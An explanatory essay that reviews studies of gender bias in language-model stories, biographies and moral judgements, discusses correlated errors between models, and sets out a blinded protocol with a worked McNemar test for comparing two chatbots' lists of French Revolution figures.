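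If nothing else is known about a person, the average may be the best available guess, but a model that makes the same guess every time leaves out everyone who differs from the average. Suppose that 77% of the people in an occupation are men. A program that always guesses "man" is right 77% of the time, but it never describes anyone in the occupation as a woman. A program that guesses "man" in 77% of cases and "woman" in the rest is right only about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²).

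Language models can give nearly every worker in an occupation the same gender. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models write more than 1.5 million profiles of invented American workers in 41 occupations, using prompts that didn't specify gender. In the median occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium gave all workers the same gender, while GPT-4 did so for 99% of them and Gemini 2.5 for 89%. A reader who sees one profile of a male engineer has no reason to object, because the pattern appears only over many runs.

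### Children's stories for daughters and sons

Most large studies of how chatbots describe women and men use fiction, where the model has to invent whatever the prompt leaves open. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) used counterfactual pairs to test whether a bedtime story changes with the gender of the child who will hear it.

The prompt asked for an English story of 100 to 200 words with a moral. The researchers varied the model, the family's country of origin, the narrator (such as a mother, an uncle or a family doctor) and the child's gender, and generated five stories for each combination:

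16 models × 35 countries × 12 narrators × 2 genders × 5 runs = 67,200 stories

After removing failed outputs and refusals, they had 62,873 stories. They used psychologists' dictionaries to count words associated with different qualities. The percentages in the table compare stories for sons with stories for daughters and adjust for the model, country and narrator.

| Kind of word | Daughters, per 1,000 words | Sons, per 1,000 words | Difference for sons |
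|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |

These differences are consistent but small. A 150-word story contains on average about 4.8 agency words if it is for a daughter and 5.2 if it is for a son, a difference no parent could notice in one story. Career words were more than twice as frequent in stories for sons, but the whole collection contained only 320 of them.

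The ratio of agency words to communion words was 16% higher in stories for sons than in stories for daughters. It was higher for sons in all 15 models with enough usable stories, although the result for Mistral 7B could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, about 50%. When the researchers pooled the models, agency words were more frequent for sons, and communion words for daughters, under every narrator and country.

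Each story has a moral, so the pattern also suggests how boys and girls should behave. A son hears slightly more about being bold and a daughter slightly more about being friendly, although the prompt includes nothing about what either child likes. Muthukumarana and colleagues don't object to personalised stories, but they hold that changing only the child's gender shouldn't systematically narrow the abilities, activities and roles that the stories offer.

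Masoudian and colleagues told five models which trait a simple children's story should involve, then measured how much of the story was about men or women. Psychologists associate some of the 25 traits with men (assertiveness, aggressiveness) and others with women (empathy, gossiping). The collection has 148,082 stories, including some with no specified trait and some with two or six.

The researchers counted gendered words, such as "madame" or "Patrick", and calculated a gap for each story:

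gap = male share of gendered words − female share

A gap of 0 means equal shares, and a gap of 0.43 means about 72% of the gendered words are male. The table shows average gaps for stories with no trait and with one trait. The one-trait figures are calculated from the changes the paper reports.

| Model | No trait | One trait associated with women | One trait associated with men |
|---|---|---|---|
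| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.01 |

In the four larger models, the traits shifted the stories in the direction the stereotypes predict. Masoudian and colleagues write that feminine traits reduce the bias towards men, which is correct if bias means unequal numbers. But a request for a story about gossiping may bring in more women because the model associates women with gossip, in which case the count looks fairer because of a stereotype.

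### What word counts miss

Counting words is easy and repeatable, but readers may judge a story differently. To check this, Muthukumarana and colleagues had three people compare 50 pairs of stories. The reviewers agreed well with each other about agency, communion, ability and family emphasis, with scores of 0.76 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Their judgements matched the word counts only for communion, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.25 for agency, 0.12 for family and 0.04 for ability, and with so few pairs none of these three differs reliably from zero. The finding about sons and agency is therefore about vocabulary and doesn't establish that boys' stories have bolder heroes. The dictionaries also count words about every character, and the main character may not share the child's gender.

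A chatbot was not a good substitute for the reviewers either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged the same pairs, and its agreement with the reviewers was between 0.18 and 0.36 on the four main criteria. GPT-4o's answers were much closer to a crowd's average when Eloundou and colleagues asked it about harmful stereotypes, but rating a whole story for agency is a different task.

Close reading can find patterns that no dictionary lists. In *He’s tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, an opinion article in a South African newspaper, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) describe 112 story prompts that they gave to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, using twelve names. They report that men in the stories got plans, ambitions and futures, while women got emotions, relationships and people to care for.

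This observation is perceptive, because a story can contain plenty of agency words and still leave its heroine with nothing to do after it ends. But it is limited evidence. If the 112 prompts were spread evenly, each chatbot wrote only two or three stories for each name. McKenna and Tshuma read the stories themselves, knowing the names and the subject of the test, and the article gives neither counts nor a coding sheet. Schalk is also an Afrikaans name and Nompilo an African one, so the two names differ in ethnicity as well as gender.

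Other researchers could measure this pattern by replacing the names and pronouns in a few hundred stories and having judges answer a fixed question about each one, such as whether the main character has a plan at the end. If characters who originally had women's names had plans less often, the evidence would no longer depend on two readers' impressions.

### From fiction to history

A model has less to invent when it answers a history question than when it writes a bedtime story. It has learned facts about Madame Roland, so it may rely less on gender to fill in details. But it has also learned from two centuries of writing about her, some of it full of clichés. Results on bedtime stories can't show which influence is stronger.

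*More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues) examined biographies and personas of invented people that recent models wrote for various occupations when the prompt left gender open. Women appeared more often than men, but the words used for women and men still differed significantly, and many of the differences were linked to stereotypes. A model can therefore stop leaving women out and still describe women and men in stereotyped ways. The evidence isn't uniform. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), essays about men and women had nearly equal shares of agentic sentences (0.610 and 0.591) under a neutral prompt.

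No published study seems to have coded current models' descriptions of historical figures for the five forms of stereotype. Whether the patterns found in fiction also occur in answers about the Revolution is untested. Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, would be an obvious place to study descriptions of real historical women, but the research reviewed in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) concerns length, citations and politics, and the paper's own comparison of 1,394 pairs of articles is about political ideology.

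### Does a chatbot only mirror its sources?

A stereotype in a chatbot's answer reaches the pupil who reads it, even if the chatbot merely reflects what people have written. People often object that the sources are then to blame, and the sources do have faults. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, reports that Wikipedia's terms and images tend to reflect existing gender bias. The objection matters more for the remedy, because better sources would help a model that copies them faithfully but might not help one that exaggerates them.

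Telling the two apart requires texts by people on the same task. If human biographies mention a spouse for 40% of women and 10% of men, the gap is 30 percentage points. A model with a gap of 30 points reflects the human texts, one with 60 amplifies their bias and one with 10 reduces it. The comparison can be written as a ratio:

amplification = gap in the model's texts / gap in human texts

A ratio of 1 means reflection. The ratio becomes unstable when the human gap is close to zero, so reports should always include both gaps alongside it.

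Wan and Chang measured such gaps in agency. In human-written biographies of men, 68.9% of sentences were agentic and 31.1% communal, a margin of 37.7 points. The margin for women was 27.6 points, so the gender gap was 10.1 points. The table compares this gap with those of three small, older models. The ratios are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Type of text | Comparison texts | ChatGPT | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Ratio |
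|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10.1 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 0.8–1.1 |
| Reviews of professors | 1.9 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 11.5 | 3.5–6.2 |
| Reference letters | 4.6 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 2.0–2.3 |

Wan and Chang conclude that models are more biased than people, but for biographies, the type of text closest to history, two of the three models had a smaller gap than the human texts. The comparison is also imperfect because the human biographies describe real people whose careers differed, while the models generated fictional ones from a name, age, race, gender and occupation.

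The reviews are better evidence of amplification, but the small average gender difference in the human-written ones combines large differences in both directions. In accounting, students' reviews of men were far more agentic than their reviews of women, and in fine arts the reverse was true. Both results are based on few reviews of women.

Wan and Chang couldn't find a public collection of letters written by people, so they used comparison letters that models had written from detailed biographical information. The last row suggests that models rely more on gender when they have few facts about a person. If so, a chatbot may describe Madame Roland fairly but fall back on clichés for Pauline Léon.

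van der Linden and colleagues used employment statistics as their baseline instead of human texts. Their models did exaggerate the gender divide between occupations overall, but in 27 of 164 combinations of a model and an occupation, the majority was the opposite of the real one. Women are 23% of American chefs, for example, and between 59% and 100% of the chefs that the models invented. In 20 of the 27 cases the switch was towards women, which the researchers attribute to attempts by developers to correct bias. These figures show that the models don't mirror the workforce, but the texts they learned from may not mirror it either.

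The animal stories allow a more direct comparison, because people and models continued nearly the same sentence. Among the river animals that had a gender, about 8% were female in the models' stories, compared with a quarter in people's, so the models amplified people's tendency to make the animals male.

The models left some kinds of animal without a gender more often than others. The University of Washington (2026) describes an earlier survey of 300 popular children's books in which most kinds of animal were usually male, but cats, ducks and birds leaned slightly female. Finkley and colleagues report that, in the river stories, the models left 89% of cats and 99% of birds without a gender, compared with 53% and 64% in people's stories. The models left dogs without a gender in only 36% of stories, less often than people did. Gender was thus missing most often from the animals that books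 most often make female, which would not have happened if the models had simply copied the pattern in those books.

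## What two models can agree in getting wrong

Comparing two answers shows only where they differ. If Model A and Model B both leave Olympe de Gouges out of their lists of French Revolution figures, the comparison won't reveal the omission. The table gives the four possible cases, where "biased" means that a model leaves out women whom the baseline includes.

| | Model B is not biased | Model B is biased |
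|---|---|---|
| **Model A is not biased** | Both lists include the women: no difference | Only A's list includes them: a difference |
| **Model A is biased** | Only B's list includes them: a difference | Neither list includes them: no difference |

The reader sees only whether the lists differ. Matching lists may both be sound or both be faulty, and when two lists differ, either one may be faulty. The list with more women isn't necessarily the better one. If one chatbot names the fifty-six signers of the Declaration of Independence and another adds Mary Katherine Goddard, the second list is wrong, because she printed the signers' names but wasn't one of them.

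### Bias without a difference, and a difference without bias

All of these cases occur among real chatbots. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, gave the same two tests to ten models that nine companies released between April 2025 and June 2026. They used the ordinary websites and apps for every model but one, and opened a temporary chat for each run so that nothing carried over from earlier runs. Both tests are counterfactual, so they show for each model whether gender changes the answer.

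In one test, the researchers asked each model whether it is OK to abuse a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, and the model had to reply with a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Other versions had a man as the victim, torture in place of abuse, or both. Each model got each of the four versions 50 times. The table shows the average ratings.

| Model | Abuse, woman | Abuse, man | Torture, woman | Torture, man |
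|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
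| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |

Comparing two models' answers only about abusing a woman does not show whether either model has a gender bias. Llama 4 Scout answers 1 and DeepSeek answers 7, which makes DeepSeek look hostile to women. But each model gives the same answer for a man as for a woman, so neither shows gender bias here. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3.6 both answer 1 about a woman and seem to agree, but when the victim is a man, Llama 4 Scout still answers 1 and Qwen3.6 answers 7.

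Seven of the ten models rated at least one kind of violence as significantly more acceptable when the victim was a man, and none showed the reverse. The average gap was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture. The gap ranged from about a quarter of a point for abuse in Claude Fable 5 to the full six points in Qwen3.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 8 times and Claude Fable 5 refused 16 times, always when the victim was a woman. The averages exclude these refusals, so the true gaps are larger if a refusal expresses disapproval.

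Bolzoni and Capraro cite experiments from 2016 in which people, too, were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman. They suggest that the models may amplify an intuition already present in their training data, but they can't confirm this because the companies don't disclose how they trained the models. The test also used only one extreme scenario, and only in English.

### Forty phrases, ten imagined writers each

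In the other test, the models read a short phrase written in the style of a schoolchild, such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!", and had to imagine a writer with a name, an age and a gender. In 17 of the 20 pairs of phrases, one phrase fitted a stereotype about girls and the other a stereotype about boys. The other three pairs were controls, in which the phrases stated the writer's gender. Each model got each of the 40 phrases ten times.

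Bolzoni and Capraro code a girl as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary child as 0.5, and calculate an inclusivity index for each phrase:

inclusivity = average of |stereotypical answer − actual answer|

For the doll phrase, the stereotypical answer is 1. If a model imagines seven girls, two boys and one non-binary child, the index is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.25. An index of 0 means the model always followed the stereotype, and 1 means it always went against it.

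| Model | Feminine phrases | Masculine phrases | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.311 | 0.013 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.315 | 0.038 | Yes |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.250 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.158 | 0.391 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.065 | 0.275 | Yes, but not without the control phrases |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.158 | 0.198 | No |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.160 | 0.135 | No |
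| Claude Fable 5 | 0.115 | 0.120 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 | No |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.075 | 0.085 | No |

Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes described a boy who loves dolls, but almost never a girl who loves Superman. Mistral Small 4 tended to do the opposite. A reader who compared the two models on the Superman phrase would probably conclude that Gemini relies more on stereotypes. The same reader would reach the opposite conclusion from the doll phrase.

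The five models without a significant difference treated both kinds of phrase about equally, but they still followed stereotypes. Judging by its scores, GPT-5.5 gave the stereotypical answer roughly nine times out of ten for both girls and boys. No model scored above 0.391 on either kind of phrase, and excluding the control phrases could raise that figure to 0.46 at most. The models differ in which stereotype they relax, as the paper's title suggests, but all ten followed the stereotypes more often than not. Someone who compared GPT-5.5 and Grok on the doll phrase would most likely get a girl from both, and so would not notice the bias they share.

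Several of the companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently given how much models vary.

### A bias against men in ten models

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much more uniform behaviour. Its test, GAMA-Bench, contains 1,298 scenarios in which someone describes their own bad behaviour and asks a chatbot about it. In one, the writer has diverted money meant for feeding bees in winter and told their partner to trust their vision. Each scenario has a version that begins "I am a man" and one that begins "I am a woman". Language models drafted the scenarios without specifying gender, and other models and human experts then screened them for hidden gender clues. Ten models replied to both versions, and Gemini 3 Pro measured how they phrased their replies.

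In conflicts between partners, all ten models were harsher on men on all six measures. On average, they put full blame on men 23 percentage points more often and rated men's behaviour 0.40 points more severe on a five-point scale, while women's share of empathy was 9 points higher. In conflicts at work or in public, the gap in full blame shrank to 6 points and the severity ratings hardly differed.

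A comparison between models would easily miss a gender bias they share. In the conflicts between partners, six of the ten models put the full blame on men in 85–90% of cases, so their replies to a man would look about equally strict. The same six put the full blame on women in only 61–70% of cases. This gap appears when the writer's gender is changed and the model is kept the same.

In the conflicts between partners, when the researchers changed the writer's gender, they also changed the partner's, so the offender and the victim were always of opposite genders. The models may have been stricter with men because the victim was a woman, not because the offender was a man. The public conflicts avoid this problem because only the writer's gender changes, and the gaps there were smaller.

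Si and colleagues also had three people compare 200 pairs of replies, with both replies in each pair coming from the same model. The reviewers didn't know the writer's gender, the model or the hypothesis. They agreed fairly well on which reply was more punitive, more sympathetic, more instructive or more blaming (0.61 to 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and their majority view matched Gemini's measurements in 76–83% of cases. People can evidently recognise such differences when asked specific questions.

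### How models can favour women and still leave them out

Bolzoni and Capraro review earlier studies that also found models favouring women. In one of these, *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements*, Bajaj, Lei and colleagues (2024) showed ten models 908 pairs of short stories that differed in the main character's gender, and asked whether the character had acted morally. They report that GPT models favoured women in 68–85% of cases, but this counts only the pairs in which a model judged the two stories differently. GPT-4 Turbo did so for 18% of pairs and favoured the woman in 85% of those, or about 15% of all pairs. The researchers had also selected stories likely to produce different verdicts, so the rate for ordinary stories is probably lower.

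In Chen, Zhan and colleagues' *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten models wrote story openings about people in 106 occupations, 75 times for each occupation. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only five. But when the researchers ranked the occupations by their share of men, every model's ranking was closer to people's stereotypes about jobs than to American employment figures. A model can therefore make most of its lawyers women and still treat some jobs as much more masculine than others.

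Chen and colleagues suspect that the surplus of women comes from the training that follows pre-training. GPT-2 XL, which predates the widespread use of such training, wrote male main characters in 82% of its stories. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since GPT-2 XL differs from the newer models in many other ways.

These results are consistent with the evidence that models leave women out. A model can make every invented lawyer a woman, but to answer a factual question it has to draw on a record that men dominate. Most of the characters in GPT-4o's stories were women, but in Biester's Olympic test its answers leaned towards the men's results.

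Leniency towards women can also come from a stereotype. If a model treats men as the people who act and women as the people things happen to, men will get more of the blame as well as more of the credit. Such a model might leave Charlotte Corday out of its list of main actors, then explain her killing of Marat more gently than it would a killing by a man. A single bias score that counted the leniency in women's favour and the omission against them could be zero even though the model had both faults.

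### How much a second model adds

A second model is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose that Model A and Model B each leave out an important woman on 30% of history questions. If their omissions are unrelated, both fail on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of questions, and Model B exposes 70% of Model A's omissions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that also covers related mistakes:

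P(both wrong) = p<sub>A</sub>p<sub>B</sub> + ρ × √(p<sub>A</sub>(1 − p<sub>A</sub>)) × √(p<sub>B</sub>(1 − p<sub>B</sub>))

Here p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0.39, both models fail on about 17% of questions, and comparison with Model B reveals only 43% of Model A's omissions, falling to none when ρ is 1.

The figure of 0.39 is a real average. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it among nine models from seven developers, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

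effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

With a correlation of 0.391, nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), and two models to about 1.4. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people are roughly twice as independent.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. Kohli's three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models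 tended to share more errors, even across companies. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

A question about the Revolution's main actors is more open than the ones in these tests, and the evidence on open questions is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for things like mottos, product descriptions and metaphors. The average similarity in meaning between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts.

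Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, because any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. They found that answers to the same prompt score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. Very similar pairs were still two to three times as common in the original data as among these answers. Neither team collected answers from people, so it's unclear whether models repeat each other more than human writers do. But in both sets of data, answers concentrate heavily on one idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

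In *GenderBench*, Pikuliak (2025) ran 14 tests of gender bias on 12 models from six developers and found very consistent patterns. The models wrote too many female characters and mostly gave male characters stereotypically male roles or traits. Pikuliak suggests that developers use similar training methods and sometimes train on their competitors' outputs. Using their own tests and newer models, Bolzoni and Capraro found much less agreement between models, so the similarity between two models seems to depend heavily on the task.

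None of these studies measured how often two chatbots leave the same women out of a history answer, but the correlations suggest that a second chatbot is more useful for finding names to check than for confirming that a list is complete. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Similarly, if only one of 15 lists includes Pauline Léon, a majority vote discards her, while a reader who looks up every name may find that she belongs there.

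*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) shows that agreement between models can be a good sign of a correct answer when their errors are largely unrelated, because their wrong answers then tend to differ. The paper also describes a "shared-error floor", the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer, so that no measure of agreement can detect the error.

### A reference that no chatbot wrote

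To tell the four cases in the table apart, the reader has to check each model's answer separately against an outside source, such as a specialist's list or a recent scholarly survey of the Revolution. If the survey discusses Olympe de Gouges at length and neither list includes her, the reader can see the omission even though the lists agree. For the Declaration of Independence, the reader can check the signatures to see which list is wrong.

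A third chatbot is a poor substitute because it may have the same fault. Kim and colleagues show that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models because it marks their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A chatbot's estimates can still help reveal some faults. In *Synthetic History*, a comparison with GPT-4o's estimates suggested that an image generator showed too many men in historical scenes, even in scenes of cooking and dining.

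*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) shows that, without human answers for comparison, agreement between models can make them look more reliable than they are. Three recent models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, diagnosed pupils' difficulties in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. Their agreement with one another was 0.755 to 0.781 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the human diagnoses was 0.524 to 0.597.

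An outside reference can also show that an apparent shared bias matches an existing imbalance. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found that three models recommended mostly male scholars, but in almost the same gender proportions as the real field. The models therefore didn't add to the imbalance, though whether a model should reproduce it is a question about which baseline to use.

Readers can find some shared errors without a reference by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. For the French Revolution, a reader could ask both models for the main actors and then, in new chats, ask whether Olympe de Gouges was one of them. If both models left her out but now say yes, they have probably omitted someone they would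 count as important. They may also say yes just because the question suggests it, so the reader should ask about a few minor figures too. The check only works if the reader already knows her name. It also misses consistent errors, such as when both models leave her out and then deny that she mattered.

The reference also has to be independent of chatbots. A web page on the forgotten women of the Revolution may have been written by a chatbot, and could then have the same omissions it is supposed to reveal. A book by a named historian who cites sources is safer.

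## From one pair of answers to a finding

Suppose a reader asks two chatbots for the main actors of the French Revolution and checks both lists against a recent history of the period. Model A's list includes no women, while Model B's includes Olympe de Gouges, whom the book discusses at length. The reader has found an omission in one answer, but would need many more answers to conclude that Model A omits women more often than Model B does, because two runs of a single model can differ just as much.

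### Why one pair proves little

If a model names a woman on a share *p* of its runs, the chance that exactly one of two runs names a woman is:

P(two runs differ) = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

If a model names a woman on half its runs, a reader who unknowingly compared the model with itself would see a difference in 50% of pairs (2 × 0.5 × 0.5). If it names a woman on 90% of its runs, the reader would still see a difference in 18% of pairs.

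A single pair can also make the wrong model look better when the models really differ. Suppose Model A names a woman on 60% of runs and Model B on 40%. Only A's answer names a woman in 36% of pairs, only B's does in 16%, and the answers match on this point in the other 48%. The wrong model therefore looks better in 31% of the pairs that differ (16 out of 52).

Running the same prompt ten times on each model gives only a rough estimate of how often it names a woman. If a model names a woman in half of its answers over the long run, a set of ten runs will still contain three or fewer such answers, or seven or more, about a third of the time. Even a hundred runs of the Revolution question would only show how the models answer that question. In Biester's Olympic test, models leaned towards men in fencing and towards women in gymnastics, so a general claim about history needs many different prompts.

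### The protocol

A researcher who chooses the baseline or the outcome after reading the answers may unintentionally choose whichever makes the difference look larger.

1. Fix the question and the baseline. Write down what the study will compare, for example whether Model A leaves out expected women on more prompts than Model B. For each prompt, use two or three recent histories to list the women, groups and events that a good answer could include.
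2. Write varied prompts. Cover several periods, countries and subjects, and ask for a fixed number of names so that a longer answer has no advantage. Include a few prompts to which an all-male list is the right answer, such as the signers of the Declaration of Independence, to catch a model that adds women who don't belong.
3. Fix the language and settings. Copy each prompt exactly, and in French or Spanish avoid masculine plurals, which can push the answers towards men. Record the date, the full version name of each model, any system prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model selects tokens. Treat web search and memory the same way for both models.
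4. Repeat the runs. Decide how many in advance, open a new chat for each one, and keep every answer, including refusals.
5. Strip names and formatting. Turn each answer into plain text without bold type, headings or bullet points, and delete any mention of the chatbot or its maker. Keep the originals.
6. Randomise left and right. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which model's answer goes on the left, and give the key to someone who isn't judging.
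7. Code every answer. Two judges fill in the same coding sheet separately, and discuss their disagreements only after both have finished.
8. Reveal the models. Match the completed sheets to the models and carry out the analysis planned in the first step.

Word choice can still reveal which model wrote an answer, so the judges should guess the model after coding each answer, as a check on the blinding. The answers should be assigned to the left or right side at random because judges may read the left-hand answer more carefully, or get tired before they reach the right-hand one.

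### A short coding sheet

The sheet should ask about things the judges can point to in the text. The first four questions are about omission and the last four about stereotype.

| Question | What the judge records |
|---|---|
| 1. How many people does the answer name? | A number |
| 2. How many of them are women? | A number and the names |
| 3. Which women on the baseline list appear? | The names |
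| 4. For each event on the baseline list in which women acted, does the answer say so? | Yes, no, or event not mentioned |
| 5. What does the answer say each person did? | The exact words, or "nothing" |
| 6. Does it mention the person's spouse, parents or children? | Yes or no, and whether this helps answer the prompt |
| 7. Does it describe the person's looks, warmth or emotions? | Yes or no, with the exact words |
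| 8. Does it state as fact how women or men are, or should be? | Yes or no, with the exact words |

Judges answer questions 5 to 7 for every person named, including the men, so the researcher can compare how the answer describes women and men. Copying out the words lets other people check the judgement.

The judges should try the sheet on a few answers that won't count towards the result. If one judge counts "the king's wife" as naming a woman and the other doesn't, they need a written rule, for example that a description counts if it can refer to only one person. When a text leaves someone's gender open, the judges should record "unclear" rather than guess.

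### An invented example with 40 prompts

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a researcher gives each of 40 historical prompts once to Model A and once to Model B. The researcher then records whether each answer names at least one woman.

| | B names a woman | B names no woman |
|---|---|---|
| **A names a woman** | 10 | 14 |
| **A names no woman** | 4 | 12 |

Model A names a woman on 24 of the 40 prompts (60%) and Model B on 14 (35%). McNemar's test (1947) checks whether chance could easily produce such a gap. It uses only the 18 prompts on which the models differ.

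If the two models were equally likely to name a woman, each of the 18 differences would be like the toss of a fair coin, with heads for "only A" and tails for "only B". The chance of getting exactly *x* tails is:

f(*x*) = C(18, *x*) × (1/2)<sup>18</sup>

C(18, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* tosses out of 18. There are 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, equally likely sequences of heads and tails, and the number with four tails or fewer is:

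1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060 = 4,048

The chance of four tails or fewer is thus 4,048 / 262,144, or 0.0154. A split of 14 to 4 in Model B's favour would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles this figure:

*p* = 2 × 0.0154 = 0.031

This *p*-value is the chance of a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 4 if the models were equally likely to name a woman, not the chance that the models are equal. Researchers commonly treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant, and by that standard chance doesn't easily explain why Model A named women on more of these prompts.

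This calculation is the exact version of the test, described by Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They found it too cautious. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, its false alarm rate averaged 2.0%, although a threshold of 0.05 allows up to 5%. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value, giving 0.031 − 0.012 = 0.019 here. The mid-*p* version's false alarm rate did not exceed 5% in any of their scenarios, and *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI models, notes that researchers often prefer this version for small and moderate samples.

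Many researchers still use the older versions. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), for instance, uses the exact test when fewer than 25 pairs differ and an approximate formula with a correction when there are more. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both. The choice of version doesn't change the conclusion in the invented example, but it would with a split of 14 to 5, where the exact version gives 0.064 and the mid-*p* version gives 0.041. The plan should name the version and the threshold, because a researcher who hasn't chosen a version in advance might be tempted to pick the smaller number.

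The comparison is fairer when both models get the same prompts, because almost any model will mention more women when asked about queens than when asked about generals. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with a Llama model, notes that pairing controls for each item's difficulty.

Forty prompts are enough to detect only large differences. Fagerland and colleagues calculated how many pairs each version of the test needs to detect a real difference 80% of the time. For a difference of 25 percentage points, as in the example, the exact test needed 49 pairs and the mid-*p* test 43. For 15 points, they needed 113 and 104. These figures are averages over several settings, and the researchers warn against using them to plan a particular study, but they show roughly how fast the required number grows as the difference shrinks.

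Repeated runs need a different analysis because answers to the same question will resemble each other. If the researcher runs each of the 40 prompts five times, including one about queens, the 200 pairs of answers are not 200 independent observations. The researcher would do better to calculate, for each prompt, the share of runs in which each model names a woman, and then compare the 40 pairs of shares. For rates, as opposed to yes-or-no results, *MameLoshnLM* uses a paired *t*-test, which checks whether the average difference within pairs is larger than chance would explain.

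### Why the test misses shared omissions

The calculation excludes the 12 prompts on which neither model named a woman and the 10 on which both did. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains that pairs on which two measurements agree carry no information about a difference between them. If the researcher added 400 prompts on which neither model named a woman, the *p*-value would still be 0.031. But Model A's share would fall from 60% to 5% and Model B's from 35% to 3%, and almost everyone would say that both models leave women out.

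A researcher therefore has to report the shares as well as the *p*-value and check the 12 "neither" prompts against the baseline. If the baseline includes women for nine of them, both models omitted women on those nine, and their all-male answers to the other three, such as the one about the signers, were correct. The 10 "both" prompts need checking too, because Model A may name a different woman each time while Model B always names Marie-Antoinette.

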